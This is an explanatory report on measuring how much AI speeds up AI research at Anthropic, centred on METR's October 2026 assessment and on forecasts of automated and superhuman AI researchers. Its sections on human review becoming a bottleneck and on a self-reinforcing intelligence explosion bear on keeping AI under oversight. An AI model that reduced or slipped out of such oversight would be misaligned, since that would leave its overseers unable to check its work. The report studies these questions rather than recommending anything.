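| System card | Fewer than 20 power users | Uplift from the new model | 2x (median), over 3x (mean) |
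| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Output compared with no AI, on work they would have done anyway | about 4x (median) |
| October 2026 | Staff who voted in Slack | Speed at their own work with the best internal model | about 12x (mean) |

The surveys differed in respondents, question wording and type of average, so their answers are not directly comparable. The March question excluded work that people took on only because of AI, which should have lowered the figure relative to August. The rise from 1.5x to 4x is therefore probably partly real, although research teams may gain more from AI than the mixed group surveyed in August.

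The 12x figure is hard to believe as a speed-up of people's old work. To do the same job 12 times as fast, someone could have spent at most 3 hours and 20 minutes of their old 40-hour week on things AI does not speed up, and meetings alone could take that long. The figure is more plausible as a speed-up on new tasks, which include work that people do only because AI has made it quick.

### METR's objections to a survey

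Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey was of little use for judging the level of risk.

METR objected to the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the survey and the coarse answer options. If 18 randomly chosen people all say that a model cannot replace a researcher, up to about 15% of the whole staff could still think it can, at 95% confidence. The report had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR added that people find it hard to estimate their own gains from AI, as its trial of developers had shown.

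A larger survey would not have fixed the whole argument, because Anthropic had mainly considered whether AI could fully automate research, and AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, well before that. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the published evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested the model could not do the work, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field.

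METR recommended larger surveys with finer-grained answers and more use of other indicators. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report it reviews also relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal research tests and Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### Code, agents and hiring

Code records do not depend on anyone's memory. At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

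Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In the GitHub study described earlier, a similar increase in lines of code came with only 20% more releases. Anthropic's pull requests per engineer rose 67% when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code, though they were using the weaker models of 2025.

Thomas Kwa of METR argues that an eightfold rise in code still implies a researcher uplift of more than 2x. Under the production function introduced at the start, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8x, for someone who spends half their time coding, and 2x for someone who spends a third. Kwa assumes that each line is worth as much as before. If half the new lines were padding, the effective increase in code would be fourfold, and the uplifts would be 2x and 1.6x. Others at METR disagree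 with Kwa's conclusion.

Some of the new code is work that engineers would otherwise have put off for years. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. As with the academic's website, the gain in value is probably much smaller than the gain in speed.

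AI generates 50% of Google's new code, according to Chan and colleagues. This share is a weak measure of speed. If Google's engineers still write as much code as they used to, the total has doubled, but if AI has only taken over half of their typing, the total has not changed. Google may also count AI-generated code differently from Anthropic, so Google's 50% and Anthropic's 80% may not be comparable. Chan and colleagues also cite forecasts from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which don't measure what AI already does in their laboratories. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was a few years away.

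By August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked about six hours for every hour that employees worked. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, because an agent may write as much code in that time as a person writes in a week, or spend it waiting for a test to finish. At that ratio, though, people's attention is spread thinly. An employee who supervises six agents can give each of them at most ten minutes an hour, and only by doing no other work.

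Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Claude already does part of the review, checking every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When Anthropic ran this check on past code, it found that the check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its chat website. Many employees believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by the time Anthropic published the essay. This makes it easier to justify lighter review, but harder to check whether lighter review is enough.

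Hiring is a competing explanation for faster progress. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. If a company doubles its research staff and AI doubles each person's output, total research output quadruples, but AI accounts for only one of the two doublings. A second researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Anthropic's shift away from junior technical hires, mentioned earlier, is consistent with agents doing the work beginners used to do, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

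### How METR assessed Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far to measure how much AI speeds up AI research overall. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. The benchmark data covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to them.

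METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Chan and colleagues include compute distribution among their recommended metrics. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether safety research keeps a constant share of computing power as progress speeds up.

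### The capability index

The main statistical evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

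The index uses item response theory, a method also used in many school exams. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. In the simplest version, the chance that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model one point above that solves it 73% of the time. The index can therefore compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests.

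Under the same formula, rising from 95% to 98% takes about as much extra ability as rising from 50% to 73%, but on a 100-question test it means only three more correct answers. A few faulty questions on an easy benchmark can therefore change a model's score considerably. Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on a growing number of its benchmarks.

To detect acceleration, analysts fit one line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. METR found that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

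The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed difficulty of the tasks. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

Newer models have also raised the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5x and a later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7x. METR reached 1.9x after it added newer internal models. The data from public models alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, with an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change more likely, which is probably the most valuable evidence that METR's access added to the benchmarks.

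An index can grow faster for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in its public index sped up by 90% in April 2024, almost a year before the first widely used coding agent. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. A new training method invented by people thus produced about as large a change as the one METR measured.

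### Why other developers' models lower the estimate to 1.4x

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9x to 1.4x. The estimate is the later pace of improvement divided by the earlier pace, so it falls if the earlier pace is faster. For example, if Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If adding other developers raised the earlier pace to 13.6 points and left the later pace unchanged, the ratio would be 1.4.

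METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case part of the later rise is only the scores catching up, and the true acceleration is closer to 1.4x. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Their scores would then exaggerate how fast AI was improving before October 2025, and 1.9x would be the better estimate for Anthropic.

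Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. A company that has fallen behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals already use, without any help from AI. The broader estimate is less sensitive to one company's slow period, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic, the only company whose internal data METR could examine.

### Benchmarks, records and judgement

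METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, without the limit to well-specified tasks. That limit matters because the evidence is strongest where an answer is clearly right or wrong. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work.

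| Finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Scores growing 1.9x as fast (1.5x to 2.8x) | Benchmarks, with Anthropic's models only |
| Scores growing 1.4x as fast | Benchmarks, with all developers' models |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Internal records |
| Staff about 12 times as fast | Informal polls |
| Models improving about 2x as fast (1.3x to 3x plausible) | Judgement from all the evidence, much of it secret |
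| About 80% of the current acceleration due to AI | Judgement |

The range of 1.3x to 3x covers the values that would not surprise METR's team and is not a confidence interval. The team was not unanimous even about 2x. Mowshowitz notes that METR had not expected substantial acceleration, so the conclusion does not look like wishful thinking.

METR is more certain about training compute. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggested that a jump in capability could come just from a much larger training run. Outsiders had to guess how much compute Anthropic used, but METR saw the records and confidently ruled out faster compute growth as the explanation.

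The 80% figure is a guess, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. It applies to the acceleration in October 2026, since METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the proportion. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. If the pace rose only to 1.4 times that level, AI alone raised it to 1.32 times. An increase to 1.8 times would be a major change in how quickly models improve, while a good year of hiring might produce an increase close to 1.32 times.

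Usage records play a small part in these estimates. They help show that staff rely on AI, but METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Researchers described early signs that this could change soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of its bottleneck analysis.

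### How a 12x researcher can mean 2x progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers must become much more than twice as fast for models to improve twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen its unredacted version.

Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better methods. If better methods supplied half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to be twice as fast, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If methods supplied two thirds of the earlier progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

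Better methods require both researchers and chips for experiments. In Cotra's model the two matter equally, so a twofold to threefold gain in methods with the same chips would require researchers to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra suggests a productivity gain of about 10x, because good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster.

Cotra notes that this is close to the 12x from Anthropic's polls. The match only weakly supports either figure, because it depends on how much weight labour gets. If labour counted for two thirds instead of half, a threefold gain in methods would need only about 5 times as much labour, and if it counted for one third, 27 times as much. Still, the calculation shows that large gains in researchers' productivity are compatible with modest gains in the final model, since chips and diminishing returns account for most of the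 difference.

### What Anthropic redacted and the 2x threshold

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in the report that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

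Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be valuable to any rival. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Because of the redactions, readers must take METR's word for the step from a benchmark estimate of between 1.1x and 2.9x to an overall judgement of about 2x.

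The exact figure matters because Anthropic has tied a commitment to it. According to Cotra, the company's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when capabilities progress at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its August 2026 public risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

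The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic already has.

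## How do forecasters turn these measures into takeoff speeds?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project extrapolated the growth of coding uplift to the level of the Automated Coder. The estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, gave May 2028. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the whole group forecast that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027. The August forecast depends mostly on how quickly uplift doubles, and the November forecast on a report whose main evidence is secret. Forecasters who expect chips or slow-moving firms to hold AI back give much later dates.

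### Extrapolating coding uplift

Until the summer of 2026, the group relied mainly on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can usually complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe two weaknesses of this method. Nobody knows how long an AI's time horizon must be before a company could do without its engineers, and forecasters disagree about whether the trend will steepen. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that changing the steepening parameter alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

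The group now gives coding uplift the most weight. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so uplift minus 1 is the gain from AI. The time left until the Automated Coder is

T = d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1)),

where U is coding uplift today, A is the uplift that corresponds to the Automated Coder, and d is the time in which the gain doubles.

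In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months. In the table, one estimate changes at a time.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
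| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 | June 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The two low values for today's uplift come from METR's second trial of software developers. An 18% cut in working time is a 1.2x uplift, and a 4% cut is 1.04x. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought its trial missed the people and tasks that gain most (METR, 2026). The 4x comes from Anthropic's spring staff survey, and the 32x from the group's full model.

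The forecast is least sensitive to the uplift needed, which is the hardest number to know. Raising it from 20x to 32x delays the forecast date by less than four months. Halving today's gain always adds one doubling time, so a forecaster who estimates today's uplift at 1.5x (a 50% gain) instead of 2x (a 100% gain) gets a date only five months later. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes the whole wait proportionally.

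In the full model, uplift also grows faster as coding approaches complete automation, because the group assumes that AI eventually automates every coding task. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old speed. The uplift is then 1 / (1 − f), which is 2x at 50%, 10x at 90% and 20x at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% automates only another twentieth of the work but doubles the uplift.

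Each forecaster combined the uplift method with time horizons and revenue, then adjusted the result by judgement.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three dates assume that nobody slows AI development on purpose. The forecasters nearly agree on the earliest date the Automated Coder could arrive, but their latest dates differ by decades. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the forecast from the group's earlier model and thinks it made his forecast more accurate.

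These forecasts also change often. In April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the time horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one. The uplift method leaves less room for such changes because its threshold has little effect on the forecast date.

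### Does a constant bias cancel out?

The doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x grew from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings of about two months each. Part of this rise came from Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of the long-run trend, so the group dated it as if it had appeared when the trend would have reached its level. This lengthens the period from seven months to about twelve and a half, and the doubling time to 3.5 months.

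Lifland and colleagues accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that this doesn't distort the growth rate unless the exaggeration has increased significantly. Whether a constant exaggeration leaves the growth rate unchanged depends on what people exaggerate.

If people inflate the gain by a factor of b, then reported − 1 = b × (true − 1). The true gains are 0.25/b and 3/b, so the bias cancels and their ratio is 12 for any b. The bias does not cancel if people inflate the whole multiplier, so that reported = k × true. The table applies both kinds of error to the uncorrected estimate of seven months.

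| Exaggeration | True uplift at the start | True uplift at the end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months |
| Gain reported at twice its size throughout | 1.13x | 2.5x | 2.0 months |
| Multiplier reported 20% too high throughout | 1.04x | 3.33x | 1.2 months |
| Gain accurate at the start, twice its size at the end | 1.25x | 2.5x | 2.7 months |
| Gain accurate at the start, four times its size at the end | 1.25x | 1.75x | 4.4 months |

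If surveys inflate the multiplier by a constant factor k, the true gain grows faster than the reported gain, because correcting for the inflation removes most of the small gain at the start. With a reported start of 1.25x, the true starting gain is zero at k = 1.25, and above that AI was slowing people down, so no doubling time exists. This is realistic, since developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved 20% of their time, a 1.25x uplift, when their true uplift was 0.84x. A survey answer of 1.25x is too close to 1 to be a safe starting point for an exponential. Anthropic's August 2025 survey gave a mean of 1.5x, and starting from there would lengthen the uncorrected doubling time from 2.0 to 2.7 months.

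If the exaggeration b grows over time, true growth is slower than it looks, and each doubling of b removes one doubling from the gain. Over the stretched period of twelve and a half months, one doubling of b would lengthen the doubling time from 3.5 months to 4.8. Kokotajlo's figure of 5 months is therefore roughly what a doubling of b would give, although he chose it for a different reason, partly deferring to researchers who sensed slower growth. If b quadrupled, the doubling time would be about 8 months and the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2029.

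The exaggeration has probably grown somewhat, since people increasingly use AI for work they would never have done by hand. In METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and code, the gain on new tasks was 1.2 times the gain in value when AI doubled coding speed, and 1.6 times when AI made coding five times as fast. Correcting for that increase of about a third would lengthen the doubling time only from 3.5 months to 4. But Anthropic's spring survey asked people to leave out work they took on because of AI, so this error may have shrunk.

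A bias that cancels out of the growth rate still affects the forecast through the estimate of today's uplift. If people report twice their true uplift, correcting for this moves the forecast date one doubling time later.

Comparing two models on the same task avoids self-reports. In METR's pilot, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of U, Fable 5 gave 1.8U, and the gain over working without AI grew by a factor of (1.8U − 1) / (U − 1), which is greater than 1.8 for any U above 1. The task was easy to score, and uplift on ordinary research may have grown less.

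### Revenue as another guide

The group's third method uses the leading AI developer's revenue, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster extends this relationship and guesses how much the developer will earn by the time it has an Automated Coder.

Suppose the leading developer earns $100 billion a year and the forecaster links the Automated Coder to $1 trillion. If revenue grows tenfold a year, it reaches that level in 12 months. The group expects growth to slow to between five and seven times a year, which gives 14 to 17 months. If the forecaster had guessed $3 trillion, it would take 21 to 25 months at those slower rates.

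Accountants check revenue, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to imagine a month without AI, but it is a poor measure of coding ability. A company can raise its revenue by using more of its chips to serve customers, or lower it by keeping them for research. New customers add revenue even when the models stay the same. Falling prices and a few very large customers also distort revenue, as they distort Ramp's spending records. The group acknowledges most of these problems and tries to allow for them when it chooses growth rates.

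In August Kokotajlo got similar dates from the three methods, which he found striking. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person guessed the inputs to all three. The forecasters say they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

The measures can diverge widely. *AI 2027*, the scenario that the group published in 2025, predicted what AI would achieve by given dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%. But the blog Second Thoughts notes that in the same exercise uplift had reached only 17% of its predicted level, while the revenue of the leading developers had reached 80%. Revenue then overtook the prediction. A forecaster who watched revenue would therefore have thought the scenario much closer to schedule than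 one who watched uplift. Part of the gap between the two measures arose because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Staff who work four times as fast do not improve models four times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the difference, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, has become a common reference. It amounts to

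P = 1/3 + 2/3 × L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where P is the pace of AI progress compared with the past, L is how many times faster the staff work and C is the increase in computing power for experiments. Greenblatt attributes a third of progress to growth in training compute and two thirds to better algorithms.

With L = 4 and C = 1, algorithms improve 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast, and total progress is about 1.75 times as fast. For total progress to double, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires L = 5.3. The exponent on labour, 0.55 here, is uncertain. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. Doubling total progress would require L = 21 with an exponent of 0.3, and L = 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7.

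Greenblatt defines L as how much faster everyone at the company would have to do everything, including thinking and meetings, to be as productive without AI as they now are with it. Multiplying the number of employees by the same factor would help much less, because people have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. L also differs from the uplift on new tasks that people usually report in surveys.

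Other forecasters give different requirements for doubling the pace. Kwa's comes from the analysis for METR that inferred researchers' uplift from Anthropic's code.

| Estimate by | Speed of staff needed for 2x progress | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Kwa | about 3.5x | Counts research only, without growth in training compute |
| Ryan Greenblatt | about 5x | Includes training compute |
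| AI Futures Project, in Greenblatt's reading | about 8x | Similar model with other constants |
| Ajeya Cotra | about 10x | Allows for ideas that have already become harder to find |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40x | Ten times the 4x that staff reported |

Anthropic's figure comes from its system card for Mythos Preview, which argued that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the 4x it reported, or about 40x. If the reported 4x were L, the formula would give 5.4 times the old pace at 40x. For 40x to only double the pace, the labour exponent would have to be about 0.25, just below the range that Greenblatt considers plausible.

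The disagreement shrinks if the 4x was not L. Greenblatt's own guess for that spring was about 1.55x. If that guess is right, staff reported a gain of 3 (from 1x to 4x) when the true gain was 0.55, so they exaggerated it by a factor of about 5.5. With the same exaggeration, a true 5.3x would show up in a survey as about 24x. That is six times the reported 4x, which is not so far from Anthropic's tenfold.

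Evidence since then supports Greenblatt. By October the staff's figure had tripled to about 12x, and METR judged that progress had roughly doubled. If both are approximately right, a doubling did not require ten times the uplift that Anthropic observed in April. The 12x still looks too high. Under Greenblatt's formula, it would mean progress almost three times as fast, at the very top of the range that METR finds plausible. Discounting it by the factor of 5.5 gives a true uplift of 3x and a pace of about 1.55x.

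Forecast dates depend heavily on which meaning is chosen. Greenblatt wrote in the spring that a true 4x would cut his median wait for the Automated Coder from 4 years to about 1.3. The interpretation of a survey question whose exact wording Anthropic did not publish could therefore change his forecast by almost three years.

### What changed in November 2026

METR's assessment implied that AI was speeding up progress more than the AI Futures Project had thought likely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x from METR's doubling and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the change (2^0.8 is about 1.74). In August, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three versions. The group put the new figure five months ahead of the *AI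 2027* scenario.

The surprise concerned how much speed-up AI provides before it fully automates coding. The group had lowered its estimate of this speed-up, which was the main reason *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast the Automated Coder three to five years later than the previous model did.

The November forecasts concern a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when it would be reached.

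| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's improving skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does, by degree of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing gain from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
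| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software research alone | During 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x | All of the model's inputs | February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods leave out how better AI would further speed up research, which should make their forecasts too slow. The labour uplift method relies on self-reports, which may make its forecast too fast. The full model gives the earliest date because it includes further automation. Its date moves later when the forecasters also require its runs to show an acceleration of only 1.2x in May.

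All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most confident of the three, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher even odds of arriving before 2029.

The older uplift formula shows how much difference the October poll makes by itself. In August, Kokotajlo reduced a reported 4x to 2x, which cuts the gain above 1x to a third. The same discount turns the October poll's 12x into about 4.7x. With a doubling time of 5 months, the Automated Coder would then arrive around October 2027, seven months earlier than in August's calculation. However, the 12x covers all of people's work, and the formula's input is the uplift on coding alone.

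### How much rests on one report

Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment influenced their new forecasts more than any other factor. Nearly all their methods start from Anthropic's figures or METR's account of them, so the methods' agreement on 2027 is much weaker evidence than six independent confirmations would be.

Forecasters' earlier predictions can be used to estimate how strong METR's evidence must be to change their views. Suppose a forecaster had given a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7x. To raise this to 50%, they must think METR's conclusion was 24 times as likely if the acceleration was real as if it was not. If the ratio was only 5, the chance rises to 17%. METR's staff saw internal data that could justify a high ratio. But METR disclosed that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its benchmark estimate fell as low as 1.1x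 under other reasonable choices. A total acceleration of 1.3x, the bottom of METR's plausible range, would put AI's contribution at about 1.2x, which would have surprised few people in August.

The 4% may have been too low. Mowshowitz was surprised only that others were surprised, because Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already reported an acceleration of at least 1.5x. Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Mowshowitz reports that by November Todd had extended Anthropic's series on automated research and projected that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027.

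Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers measures that do not depend on METR. They cover how much research AI carries out, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic produces the figures itself but plans to bring in outside evaluators who could check them.

METR's division of credit is also open to challenge. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the credit is below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable, so Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more chips or reassign them to experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and experiment compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the extra progress in algorithms. Applying this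 to METR's 80% gives 44%. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that finding does not cover chips used for experiments. Tadepalli's argument relies on Anthropic's incentive to add experiment compute, and the company's records would show whether it did.

The cause of past acceleration also affects future speed. Software can improve in weeks, while making and running chips requires factories and electricity. If much of the acceleration came from extra chips for experiments, keeping it going would require still more chips.

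### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

An acceleration of 1.7x is large, but if it stayed constant, it would be much less dramatic than an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement speeds up the next. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how such a short period can arise. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again with every further step, where a step is the amount of progress that used to take a year. The next step takes 6 months, the one after it 3 months, then 6 weeks, and all the steps together fit within a year. If each step raised the pace by only 40%, the total would be 21 months. If the pace stayed at twice the old one, five steps would take two and a half years. A measurement of twice the old pace in October 2026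 is compatible with all three paths.

Most of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about how strong the feedback loop is between better models and AI research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this loop into three links: better models add research labour, extra labour adds research effort, and extra effort produces better models. Davidson became much more confident in the first link, because a moderate gain in ability had produced a great deal more labour. The third link looked slightly stronger to him than before.

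Davidson updated less on the second link, where chips matter most. A doubling driven by labour rules out the strictest view, in which faster researchers achieve almost nothing without more computing power. But computing power could still run short later, when labour has grown tenfold or a hundredfold and the number of experiments has not kept up. Davidson concludes that AI will fully automate its own research sooner than he had thought. He remains uncertain that an explosion would follow, and is less convinced of it than the AI Futures Project. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

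Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If a company measures its progress over several years, part of what it credits to new ideas comes from larger runs. A takeoff that depended on software alone would not include that part. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over a few months, during which the size of their runs hardly changes, and that the effect on forecasts is therefore small. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

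### Slower forecasts

Kwa's model for METR reaches 99% automation of AI research around 2032. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa conservatively assumed that AI never automates the last part of the work, that the trend in capabilities does not steepen, and that people's remaining tasks always limit the pace. The share of work that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as models improve. Kwa assumed that this share was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x.

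The forecast date depends mainly on how much AI models must improve to automate more of the work. Kwa assumed that moving from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Kwa expects any reasonable forecasting model to show superhuman AI researchers arriving before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. The forecast dates from February 2026 and does not include METR's findings at Anthropic. Although it is comparatively slow, it still has research output rising at least 300-fold by 2035.

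Ege Erdil, a researcher who took part in a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), expects full automation to take longer, with a median date of 2040. Erdil still takes the fast view seriously, giving about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, little more than two years after the debate. The debate took place on 27 November, after METR had published its assessment, so Erdil's forecast is not simply out of date.

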